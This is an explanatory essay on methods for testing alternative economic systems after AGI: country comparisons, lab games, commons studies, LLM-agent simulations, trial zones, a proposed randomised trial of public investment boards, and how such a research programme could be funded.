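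## How alternatives could be tested

Researchers can test the claims behind a proposed economy even if no such economy has ever existed. For example, the case for worker-run firms depends on those firms investing enough, and the case for planning depends on factories reporting honestly. Researchers can test such claims using historical evidence, laboratory experiments, computer models and small trials. The hard part is estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people under different rules.

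### Comparing whole economies

When Korea and Germany were divided, each had one people living under two systems, almost as in an experiment. The Bank of Korea estimated North Korea's 2025 income per head at about 1.87 million won ($1,300), a twenty-eighth of the South's (The Asia Business Daily, *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*). But central planning isn't the only difference between the two Koreas. The North also has a hereditary dictatorship, an enormous army and international sanctions, and these confounders could have affected its income.

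Confounders can also make planning look good. North Korea's economy grew faster than South Korea's in 2024, but the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* attributes part of that growth to making weapons for Russia.

Germany is a better comparison, because GDP per head was similar in the two halves before the war. By the time East Germany collapsed, its GDP per head was less than half of West Germany's, although the eastern figure is rough because it could not be based on market prices. However, *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) found that the halves already differed in other ways before communism, and that the occupying armies treated them differently.

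| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Vote for left-wing parties, December 1924 | 40.6% | 25.4% |
| Reparations per person after the war, in Reichsmarks | 1,065 | 23 |
| Industrial capital in 1948, compared with 1936 | 69% | Over 100% |

About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. This creates a selection problem, because the people who left were not typical. About 61% of them had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of West Germans. Suppose four people earn $100 each and one earns $200. If the higher earner moves away, average income falls from $120 to $100, though nobody has become less productive.

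Removing the effect of migration wouldn't make the comparison fair either, since many people left because of the system. Becker and colleagues conclude that nobody can precisely estimate communism's effect on prosperity. But the gap is so large that planning very probably caused a good part of it.

The Indian state of Kerala is relevant to a different claim, that people can live well on a low income. Its income per head was about 20% below the Indian average when the state was formed in 1956, according to *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Kerala Model of Development Literature* (Shine and Noushad, 2026). Yet infant deaths fell from 128 per 1,000 births in 1951 to 16.5 before the end of the century. In 1981 more than 70% of its people could read, compared with about 40% across India. Kerala elected a communist government in 1957, and later governments redistributed land and spent heavily on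 schools and clinics.

Kerala's history includes confounders too. Its princely rulers had promoted schooling long before 1956, and since the 1970s many Keralites have worked in the Gulf states and sent money home. Industrial investment stagnated, and critics blamed high wages, according to The India Forum's *The Achievements and Challenges of the Kerala 'Model'*. Kerala is good evidence that a poor society can greatly improve its people's health, but weaker evidence for doing without growth, because some of the state's money came from growth elsewhere.

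Larger samples reduce the influence of any one country's peculiarities. *The Growth Consequences of Socialism* (Bergh, Bjørnskov and Kouba, 2025) compares developing countries that turned socialist after independence with others that didn't. It estimates that introducing a planned economy cut growth by about two percentage points a year in the first decade. A country that would otherwise have grown by 3% a year would be about 18% poorer at the end of the decade than it would have been without planning. But some newly socialist countries, such as Angola and Mozambique, also had long civil wars, which could have slowed their growth too. And because the sample consists of planned economies, it provides little evidence about market socialism.

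Yugoslavia is the closest historical precedent for *The Blueprint*, since its workers formally managed their firms and sold in markets. In *The boulevard of broken dreams?*, Spruk, Kovac and Garoupa (2025) studied Slovenia, then part of Yugoslavia, with a synthetic control, the method Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska's dividend. The comparison was a weighted average of countries that did not turn socialist after the war. Slovenia's growth differed from the comparison's only temporarily, and its economy then collapsed in the 1980s. This is a bad sign for worker management, but Yugoslavia was also a one-party state with a foreign debt crisis, and comparing Slovenia with a weighted average of democracies cannot separate those causes.

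Comparisons like these would be easier with a good measure of how much two systems differ. The index by Zeytoon-Nejad is one attempt. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on three scales and then calculates:

similarity = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/30

The three d's are a country's distances from a model system on the three scales. Pure capitalism scores 10 on each. The model of socialism is the Nordic average, which is 7.83 for markets, 7.26 for private ownership and 5.28 for small government. By this measure, the United States is slightly closer to Nordic socialism (0.85) than to pure capitalism (0.82).

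Adding up the distances hides important differences. An economy with Nordic markets and a Nordic-sized government but no private ownership would still score 0.76 for similarity to the Nordic countries. The index also measures similarity, not performance, so it could help researchers choose which countries to compare, but it can't show which system works better.

### Cooperation in games and on shared land

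Many alternatives rely on people contributing to a common project when they could let others do it. Economists study this with public-goods games. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and can put any number of them in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 coins. But if one player keeps her 20 while the others give theirs, she ends up with 44 and the others with 24. A player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she gives, so a selfish player gives nothing.

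Experimenters have long known that players in public goods games give more when they can pay to punish free-riders. But punishment costs both sides money, so it can leave the group worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested how punishment affects the group's welfare in 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size and whether players could talk.

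In the first wave of games, punishment raised average giving from 73% to 80% of players' coins, but it lowered the group's earnings by 11% on the researchers' scale. The effect on earnings varied widely between versions of the game. In a second wave, which repeated each version several times, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain, and the largest gain estimated in the first wave was 43%. An experimenter who had tried only one version could therefore have concluded that punishment was very helpful or very harmful. Whether players could communicate predicted the effect better than any other feature of the game.

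The 73% that people gave without the threat of punishment somewhat supports Venkatesh's hope that an economy could rely more on concern for others. But the stakes were small, some versions put the coins in the pot by default, and no group had more than 20 players or lasted more than 30 rounds. People may also give generously early on because they expect others to give in return.

The communities that Ostrom studied had their livelihoods at stake, and some had lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

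1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who contribute more benefit more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
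8. Large systems consist of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours can check this by counting cows. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities in 2010 and found good support for the principles. The communities weren't a random sample, though, and a group that gets on well may find it easier both to adopt good rules and to survive.

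The principles are hard to apply to millions of people. If one herder's cheating does $1,000 of damage, each of 50 families loses $20 and has a reason to report it. If the same damage is spread over 5 million families, each loses a fiftieth of a cent. Ostrom's eighth principle is meant to deal with this, and it has worked on a modest scale. In the Philippines, nine irrigation communities jointly maintained a dam that none could have managed alone. But a nested system for AI would need the United States and China to cooperate at the top, with no larger group to enforce the rules between them.

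### Simulated economies

A simulation can test rules that no country would try. Salesforce, an American software company, built an early example, described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). In its small simulated world, AI agents gather materials, trade and build houses. They learn by trial and error to earn as much as they can for as little work as possible. A second AI sets income taxes and learns which rates produce the best result for the whole group, while the agents learn to avoid the taxes.

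In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the AI planner set nearly the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula. This was a useful check because the right answer was already known. In a more complex simulation with four agents, the AI's taxes scored 8% higher than the formula's on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on a combination of equality and productivity. The researchers warned against applying the results to any real economy.

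An earlier version included a test with people. In the simulation, the AI's taxes had improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16%. *The AI Economist* (2020) reports that when online workers played the game, the AI's taxes and the standard formula did about equally well on that balance. The AI's taxes did better on another measure, which gave extra weight to the poor.

The choice of measure can determine which system ranks higher, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Suppose one tax system gives two people incomes of 10 and 50, and another gives them 20 and 30. The first is better by total income, 60 to 50, but the second is better if welfare is the product of the two incomes, 600 to 500. Computation can't settle which measure is right.

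Newer simulations replace the simple agents with language models that play people with jobs, memories and opinions. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated up to 100 such workers and found taxes that worked better than the standard formula, and results improved further when the workers could vote. AgentSociety, also from 2025, has 10,000 agents, and its developers used it to study a basic income. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) objects that simulators of this kind provide a setting for the agents more than a closed economy, where one agent's spending becomes another's income. If that link is missing, the simulation can't show what a basic income does to shops and wages.

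Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, fixed that problem by tracking every rupee in a simulated Nepali tourist town with 100 agents. The agents still didn't behave like people:

- When 20 agents received a windfall of 5,000 rupees each, they spent only 3% to 4% of it. People typically spend 20% to 50%.
- With twelve times as many tourists arriving, business revenue rose more than fourfold, but wages rose by only 3%, and owners changed almost no prices.
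- Replacing the language model with another one, in the same town, cut the median agent's wealth by 23%.
- After two weeks, the ranking of rich and poor agents had hardly changed. After 26 weeks, in the one run that went on that long, it had changed considerably.

A basic income tested in this simulated town would seem to do nothing for local businesses, whereas Jones and Marinescu think extra spending created jobs in Alaska. The simulated result would come from the habits of a particular language model and, in part, from the software, since the menus started out fixed and the agents seldom used their power to set prices.

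The rules of exchange matter as much as the agents do. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) had language models trade under five sets of market rules, keeping the goods and their value to the models the same. The models achieved 89% of the possible gains from trade when a central system matched sealed bids and offers, but 56% when they bargained in random pairs.

Simulated traders run by Gemini, a Google model, captured 100% of the possible gains from trade with central matching but only 35% in a continuous double auction, where traders can post or accept offers one after another. Human traders usually come close to 100% in such auctions. When simulated sellers posted fixed prices, buyers got 84% of the gains, whereas in experiments with people, posting prices usually helps the sellers. A designer who trusted these simulated traders could pick the wrong market rules.

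In 2015, the British journalist Paul Mason predicted that information technology would lead beyond capitalism. His *Will AI kill capitalism?* (November 2026) describes a wargame about Britain with five factions: the state, established companies, workers, American AI giants and China. Over six electoral cycles, the factions choose tactics that range from coexistence to mass strikes or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. Mason ran the game tens of thousands of times, and also with human players, but could not produce a stable capitalism by 2060.

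The number of runs adds less than it seems to. In Mason's game, if support for centrist democratic government falls below 40%, the state has to side with either British business or the American companies to avoid running out of money. Suppose a much simpler game in which capitalism becomes unstable the first time support falls below 40%, and support has the same chance of falling that low at each of six elections.

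| Assumed chance at each election | Chance of instability after six elections |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 88% |

Running the game 50,000 times would estimate the second column very accurately, but it wouldn't show which row describes Britain. Mason sensibly varied the starting values, but a rule that stays the same in every run can still decide the outcome. For example, Mason reasons that if wages collapse, only corporation tax will be left to fund the state. But Britain's VAT, a tax on spending, raises more than its corporation tax, and Parliament could also tax land or wealth. A wargame is still useful for discovering moves that planners hadn't considered, such as an alliance between workers and supermarkets against foreign AI companies.

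Few simulations have been seriously tested against reality. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. In 15 of them, the only check was whether the results looked realistic to a person or, in some cases, to another language model. Most relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg argue that a model needs to be accurate about whatever matters for its purpose. For a simulation of a basic income, that includes how people spend and work, but not whether their small talk is realistic.

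A simulation of an economic system would deserve more trust if it passed four tests:

- Its agents match people on the behaviour in question, such as how much of a windfall they spend.
- It predicts past events that its designers didn't use to build it. Mason's game could start in Sweden in 1976, with Swedish factions, and try to predict what happened to Meidner's plan.
- Its conclusion survives a change of language model, market rules and length of run.
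- Outsiders have the code and can look for assumptions that guarantee the result.

### Zones, charter cities and small trials

Perhaps the most important local trial of an economic system began in 1980, when China's communist government tested capitalism in four special economic zones. Foreign companies could invest there under looser rules than in the rest of the country. Shenzhen, the best-known zone, had about 300,000 people then and has more than 17 million now. Leaders could point to its success when they extended market reforms to other cities.

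Jin Wang (2013) compared Chinese cities that received special economic zones at different times. The zones attracted foreign investment and raised wages by about 8%, while living costs rose by about 5%. Comparing early and late cities removes only some of the selection problem, because the government didn't choose the first sites at random. Shenzhen, one of those sites, is next to Hong Kong, which supplied capital and a port. It also drew millions of young workers whose home villages had paid for their schooling, and a whole country can't rely on outsiders in this way.

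Charter cities would go further than most zones. The economist Paul Romer proposed in 2009 that poor countries set aside empty land for new cities with laws borrowed from successful countries, so that people could choose the new rules by moving there. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let private investors run zones with many of their own rules, and one group founded Próspera on the island of Roatán. A new congress repealed the law in 2022. Próspera's backers responded with a claim for nearly $11 billion, and in 2024 the supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional. The episode shows that a country may reject an experiment before it has had time to produce results, and the same might happen to a socialist zone in a capitalist country. It is weak evidence about whether Próspera's rules were good for its residents.

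Small trials, including the OpenResearch cash trial and most citizens' assemblies, also leave out effects that would appear only if a whole country adopted the idea, such as changes in prices. Suppose a public bank lends cheaply to ten worker-run bakeries, which buy ovens at the usual $50,000. If it did the same for every bakery in the country, there might not be enough ovens, and the price could rise to $65,000. Much of the benefit would then go to the oven makers.

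A well-designed trial can detect some of a programme's effects on people outside it. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested a programme that helped young French jobseekers. They randomly varied the share of jobseekers who got help in each of 235 local job markets, from none to all. People who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of others who were looking for the same jobs. In an ordinary trial, those losses would have made the programme look more effective than it was, because they made the comparison group do worse.

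Political reactions also depend on scale. No business lobby would pay for a campaign against ten worker-run bakeries, but Swedish employers fought Meidner's plan because it would eventually have taken control of their companies from them.

Temporary trials can also miss a policy's effects on long-run investment. Suppose a region tries out a tax that costs a factory $500,000 a year, and moving abroad would cost the owner $3 million. The owner would leave if the tax were to last more than six years, but would stay through a three-year trial. The researchers would then report that the tax had caused no capital flight.

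### Matching methods to claims

No single method is strong on all three of Wright's tests.

| Method | Desirable | Viable | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing countries | Shows how people lived, and sometimes whether they left | Best evidence on whole systems, but heavily confounded | Shows how past transitions went |
| Laboratory games | Show which rules people prefer and profit from | Test motives in small groups for short periods | Almost no evidence |
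| Studies of commons | Show what users gain and give up | Good evidence for small communities | Show what governments have allowed |
| Simulations | Depend on the chosen measure of welfare | Can expose a flaw in a design | Weak unless they predict real politics |
| Zones and local trials | Good evidence if people can join and leave freely | Test parts of a system, without national effects | Reveal some opponents, but rarely all |

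The methods work best in sequence. Simulations are inexpensive, so they can come first and eliminate designs that fail even under favourable assumptions. Laboratory games can then test whether people behave as the remaining designs require. Only designs that pass both are worth a trial that affects people's livelihoods.

### A test plan for investment boards

Benanav's public investment boards are a good candidate for a trial because a government could begin with a small fund. The trial would test whether a board weighing several aims chooses better technologies than investors who consider only profit. The numbers below are invented.

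1. A national innovation agency announces its aims, how it will measure them and which results would count as failure.
2. Each year 1,000 companies apply for money, and the agency can fund 300 projects. A public board picks its best 300 by the published aims, and a panel of professional investors picks 300 by expected profit. Neither sees the other's list.
3. The agency funds the projects on both lists, say 150, and rejects those on neither.
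4. That leaves 150 projects that only the board chose and 150 that only the investors chose. A lottery funds 75 of each.
5. After four years, there are 300 funded and 300 unfunded projects from each side's list.
6. Five years after each decision, assessors who don't know who chose a project measure its revenue, emissions, effect on jobs and safety record. They follow up the unfunded projects too.

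Researchers can use the lottery to test whether a public board can steer anything. Suppose companies complete 80% of the investors' projects that win the lottery, and still complete 72% of those that lose because private investors pay for them. Refusing public money would then stop only 8 projects in 100. With 300 projects in each group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure is very unlikely to be as high as 20 in 100.

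The agency could commit itself in advance to treating any of these results as evidence against the boards:

- **The board's projects do no better on its own aims.** In this case the board has failed at the job it was set up to do, and the extra work of weighing several aims has gained nothing.
- **A refusal stops fewer than 20 projects in 100.** The board might choose well, but it would have little influence over which technologies companies build.
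- **The board's decisions imply wildly different values for the same harm.** For example, it might give up $50 of output to avoid a tonne of carbon in one decision and $500 in the next, which is wasteful.
- **Ministers overturn more than one decision in twenty.** The government would be choosing the technologies, whatever the law said about the board.

The agency would have to keep potentially catastrophic projects out of the lottery, but the trial couldn't measure such risks even if it included them. If projects using a certain type of AI system each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, 1,200 of them would almost certainly cause none, and the trial would show no benefit from the board's refusing them.

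If the boards passed, the next step would be to let them allocate a fifth of all new investment in a few regions for at least ten years. Companies the boards refused would find it harder to get money elsewhere, so they would have much more reason to lobby, sue or move away.

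## How the research could be organised and funded

A ten-year regional trial of investment boards would need somebody to plan it, pay for it and publish the results, even embarrassing ones. No organisation does all of that today. Some researchers write about how whole societies might look after AGI, and some think tanks run trials of single policies, but hardly anyone develops a design for an economy and then tests it.

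### Who does the work now

The closest thing to a research community has formed around three workshops on life after AGI. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, names the organisers of the first as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who all helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Carlsmith gave his talk on goodness and competition there in July 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists 13 talks, ten of which lasted eight minutes or less, long enough to propose an idea but not to defend a design. Duvenaud concluded that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control, and wished the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions.

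*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* describes the second workshop, held in San Diego in December 2025, as free but invitation-only. The organisers were struck by the cost of a worldwide basic income. At $12,000 a year for each of 8.2 billion people, it would take about four-fifths of present world output. They also felt participants were starting to agree on how to approach the problem, though nobody had a good answer to it. One participant thought there had been little technical discussion of economics or politics, mostly because nobody has the job of thinking about these questions. For the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists political economy as a main theme, including whether any stable arrangement would preserve human values that don't help people compete.

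Staff at Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill's work on viatopia, do this research as their job. For example, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) bears on how widely a society should spread power. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on themselves at a dollar, and a dollar spent against factory farming at one cent. Acting alone, nobody would give anything. If they all agree to give a dollar, each person gives up $1 and gets progress they value at $10. A dictator with the same tastes and everybody's money would give nothing, because he would still value each dollar given at only one cent. The argument therefore supports spreading power widely, but only if people have a way to make such agreements and keep them. Researchers could use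 laboratory games to test whether people can do so.

The AGI Social Contract project, which began in 2025, gathers policy essays from economists and political theorists. Its planned topics included a revised global minimum tax on company profits, help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and an updated windfall clause. Most of these policies would reform the present economy rather than replace it.

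The New Institute in Hamburg, founded by the shipping entrepreneur Erck Rickmers, devoted all six of its 2024–25 programmes to the theme *Re-thinking Capitalism*. One group of fellows studied whether a democracy could run a "war economy" to deal with ecological crisis, and another studied businesses rooted in African communities. The war economy is a useful case because Britain and the United States planned much of their production in the 1940s and then went back to markets. But winning a war is a simpler goal than most that a peacetime planner would face.

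The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, has more experience with trials. In 2022 it helped run a six-month pilot in which 61 employers gave about 2,900 workers a shorter week on full pay, and 56 of the employers chose to continue afterwards. The employers had volunteered, and there was no randomly chosen comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about firms that were reluctant to try. In 2023 the institute designed a basic income trial that would pay 30 people £1,600 a month for two years, with payments totalling about £1.15 million.

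Weyl and colleagues, with a coalition of 23 people from research, industry, government and charities, call for a much bigger effort, with large, coordinated investment in what they name "sociotechnical grand challenges". They list twelve areas, including proof of identity, privacy, the value of data, law and education. They blame the failure of many "smart city" projects on experts who disagreed about which problem they were solving and what counted as evidence. Their remedies include lending civil servants to research laboratories and technologists to governments. None of the twelve areas deals with who should own AI companies. All three writers have posts at Microsoft or Google, though that may have nothing to do with the omission.

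Max Ramsahoye has proposed a new field, coordination studies, about problems that people, institutions and AI systems can solve only by acting together. He describes the movement he hopes to build around it as an updated effective altruism for the age of AGI. He has also planned a Centre for Effective Systems, which would carry out "blue skies social science research" into the long-term future of social structures. It would begin with an online forum, a wiki, a directory of existing projects and an eight-week course. The plan contains around 50 new concepts but no experiments. It dates from about 2024, when the centre was still a concept and Ramsahoye was looking for collaborators. He complains that the network he wants to serve depends too heavily on one thinker, Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose institute had not yet published its promised statement of the theory. A shared wiki might reduce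 that dependence.

Ramsahoye does better in his paper on Nozick's framework, which sets criteria for designing a civilisation. One criterion, which a modeller could check, is that the transition must be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no society could gain by closing its borders or trying to take over the others while the rest kept to the rules. His proposed middle way between leaving cultures alone and imposing one on everybody is much harder to check because, as he acknowledges, he leaves it underspecified.

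The transition to a new system gets the least attention in all this work. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the main proposals into groups and finds that they tend to describe a future society but skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing and it is unsettled who will hold power. Critics have found the same gap in socialist designs.

### Two precedents

Wright started the Real Utopias Project at the University of Wisconsin in 1991. For each book, someone wrote a detailed proposal, other scholars wrote responses, and they all met to debate it before revising their chapters. *Equal Shares*, the 1996 book on Roemer's coupon economy, was produced this way. The method makes an author commit to details and costs little more than a conference and an editor.

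Its weakness was that most of the critics belonged to the left and shared the author's broad aims. Wonnell's objections to the incentives in Roemer's model appeared two years after the book, too late to change it. A stronger version would invite people like the philosopher Jason Brennan, who answered G. A. Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* with a book called *Why Not Capitalism?*

The history of the Mont Pelerin Society suggests that funders may have to wait decades for research on alternative systems to influence government. In April 1947 Hayek invited about 40 scholars, including Milton Friedman and Karl Popper, to a hotel in Switzerland to discuss how to revive liberalism when most governments were moving towards planning. A Swiss bank paid most of the costs. The Volker Fund, an American charity, paid for the American visitors' travel and later paid Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago.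 Antony Fisher, a businessman who admired Hayek, founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955 to spread similar ideas. Margaret Thatcher, who drew on these ideas, became prime minister in 1979, 32 years after the first meeting.

This success came from timing as well as patience. High inflation and unemployment in the 1970s discredited the older policies when the society's members had worked-out alternatives ready. The Robert Schalkenbach Foundation has worked for longer with less success. It has promoted Henry George's tax on land since 1925, and many economists like the idea, but few governments rely on it. Long-term funding can help a movement prepare for a crisis, but that crisis may never come.

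The society is also a poor model for finding out whether an idea is right, because its members joined to defend a view they already held. Funders may have shaped that view. The historians Rob Van Horn and Philip Mirowski argue that pressure from the Volker Fund helped soften the Chicago economists' early hostility to big corporations. A new programme should plan for the long term, as the society did, and invite criticism, as Wright did. It should also run trials, which neither did.

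### A programme in stages

In the first year, each design team would write a specification, answering the five questions about ownership, allocation, aims, decisions and rivals. The team would also explain what the government would do in its first hundred days, who would lose, and how the design would survive the next election. A team of four might include an economist who designs rules and incentives, a lawyer, a historian of past transitions, and someone who has run a company or a government department. Weyl and colleagues' idea of lending civil servants to researchers would be a good way to find the last of these.

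Opponents would spend the second year attacking the designs. Critics of each design should include a defender of existing markets and someone who thinks the design too timid, as Hahnel thought Roemer's was. A security specialist would ask how a hostile neighbour could exploit it. A good model for handling disagreement is Kahneman and Killingsworth's joint work on income and happiness, in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as a go-between.

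Both sides would also state their predictions as probabilities. Suppose a team says there is an 80% chance that its worker-run firms will invest as much as ordinary ones, and the critics say 30%. A referee can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the firms invest that much, 0 if they don't), with lower scores being better.

| Outcome | Team's score | Critics' score |
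|---|---|---|
| The firms invest as much | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| They invest less | 0.64 | 0.09 |

This rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Over dozens of forecasts, the scores would show whose judgement deserved more weight in the next round.

Designs that survived would be tested in models and laboratory games, and then in trials. The same engineers should build the simulations for every team, so that no team controls the simulation used to judge its work. The illustrative budget below totals $100 million.

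| Stage | Years | Designs | Cost per design | Total | A design stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 12 | $0.5 million | $6 million | Its authors can't name a result that would refute it |
| Attack by opponents | 2 | 12 | $0.25 million | $3 million | Referees find a serious flaw that its authors can't repair within six months |
| Models and games | 3–4 | 6 | $2 million | $12 million | It fails on its authors' own assumptions, or people don't behave as it requires |
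| Trials | 5–10 | 3 | $20 million | $60 million | It misses targets that its authors set before the trial |
| Referees, data and audits | 1–10 | – | – | $9 million | – |
| Follow-up of trials | 11–15 | – | – | $10 million | – |

The early stages cost about as much as ordinary academic work. The Templeton Foundation gave Brennan $2.1 million for a three-year project on markets, social entrepreneurship and effective altruism, or $700,000 a year. Trials cost far more. OpenResearch paid its 3,000 participants nearly $40 million over three years, so $20 million would not fund a cash trial of that size. It would fund more research on investment boards, because an innovation agency would already have the money to invest and the programme would pay only for the measurement.

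If every design failed in the second year, the programme would have spent about $11 million and could return the other $89 million. Funders would like that, but the researchers would lose their jobs, so they have a strong reason to continue work on a weak design. The programme should therefore guarantee their contracts for five years and move people from failed designs to the others.

A bad design could also pass a trial by luck. If three useless designs each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. A second trial in a different region would cut this to under 1%. The budget doesn't cover a second trial, but a government considering the design would have good reason to pay for one.

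### Funders, researchers and reputations

People who have made money from AI are among the most likely donors, and researchers might recommend taking some of that money away. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of AI shares, and the research adds one percentage point to the chance of a tax like the one Sanders proposed, which would take half of those shares. The donor's expected loss is $5 million. Someone generous enough to give $20 million might accept that, but the expected loss for a donor with $50 billion in shares would be $250 million.

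Donors can protect their interests without suppressing any results if they fund work on dividends and retraining but never on ownership. AI companies already host some of the discussion. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), which argues for a humble and pragmatic kind of utopian thinking, appears on the website of Google DeepMind's own institute, and OpenAI offers grants for work on its policy ideas. Funders don't always get the findings they would like. Altman had long been interested in basic income, yet the OpenResearch trial he helped to fund produced some results that were unwelcome to supporters of the idea.

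To limit this influence, donors should give the whole sum at the start to trustees who choose the designs and publish every result. No donor should supply more than a quarter of the money, and this limit should include governments, since a ministry might prefer designs that give ministries more power. The trust should also avoid investing in AI companies, because its budget would then shrink whenever its researchers recommended something that hurt those companies.

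The choice of researchers is a harder problem, because people who want to spend years on alternatives to capitalism mostly dislike capitalism. Funders could pay opponents as well as designers, and let a design advance only if some of its original critics agreed that their objections had been met. This would be better than quotas for political opinions, which would be crude and easy to fake. X's Community Notes uses a similar rule. This requirement would block some good designs, because a few critics will never concede anything. The referees would therefore need to be able to replace any critic who won't say what evidence would change their mind.

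Vagueness is another way to avoid failure. If a design promises "democratic control of investment", its supporters can blame any bad result on too little democracy. Its designers should have to commit to numbers before the trial, and then describe any change to the design as a new version with its own tests. Engineers developed the early internet in a similar way, by publishing numbered proposals, called Requests for Comments, that others could criticise, and replacing them when better ones came along.

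A young economist who joined such a programme would also take a professional risk. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that work on extreme outcomes such as existential catastrophe may be difficult to publish. One remedy is to break a design into questions suited to ordinary journals. The guide gives an example from contract theory. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll proved that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of output. The proof assumes that the worker can't cause severe harm, which may be false of an AI agent or of a factory manager whose bonus depends on a planner's target. A better contract for such cases would be worth publishing even if nobody adopted the planned economy.

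Universities could reduce the reputational risk further by hosting the programme in ordinary departments and offering contracts long enough to outlast a hostile reception. Some damage is unavoidable, because even a fair test of socialist designs would annoy either socialists or their critics, depending on the results.

### Too early, too late, or a job for AI

Nobody knows whether a few companies or thousands will own advanced AI, or whether people will still have jobs, so some people would object to designing an economy for it now. Marx similarly refused to write recipes "for the cook-shops of the future", which helped leave the Bolsheviks with few worked-out plans for running an economy when they took power in 1917, and they had to improvise. Designers can deal with some of the uncertainty by writing conditional plans, with one set of rules for an economy that still needs most workers and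 another for one that doesn't. The objection is stronger against expensive trials, because a six-year study of how employees vote on investment would be worth much less if the firms had no employees by the time it ended.

People who expect AGI very soon have the opposite complaint, that a ten-year trial would finish too late. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco think AI systems that improve themselves may be only months away. Whether this is a reason not to fund the research depends on how likely they are to be right. In the invented calculation of the value of research, the benefits were thirty times the cost, while the same money spent elsewhere could produce benefits of ten times the cost. With those figures, the programme would remain the better choice as long as the chance of its being too late was below two-thirds.

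A shorter timetable would also change what to do first. A team could spend six months on the decisions that governments are likely to face soonest, such as how to take a public stake in an AI company without gaining a reason to protect it from regulation. It could draft the law, pay opponents to criticise the draft, and publish the draft with their criticisms. The work would be rushed, but legislators in a crisis would probably have less than six months.

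The last objection is that AI will soon do this research better than people can. That is a good reason to delay some of it. If AI made modelling ten times cheaper within two years, the third stage would cost $1.2 million instead of $12 million. Other parts can't wait, because nobody in 2030 can survey a region as it was in 2027. People who managed Yugoslav firms in the 1970s are now old, and their memories of how workers' councils chose investments will be lost when they die. Trials take years however capable the researchers are, because a ten-year investment needs ten years to pay off or fail.

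The programme could also use AI for calculations without leaving the conclusions to it. One AI builder Teslo spoke to expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, benevolently if people were lucky, and saw no other option. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a July 2026 workshop in Seoul where participants favoured AI that supports people's decisions over AI that makes them. The programme could follow that approach by having AI systems from several companies draft designs and look for flaws in one another's work, while people chose the aims and the failure points. An AI might well recommend a better economy than any human team, but voters would still need a way to check its advice. Results from real trials would let them do that without having to trust the AI or the company that built it.
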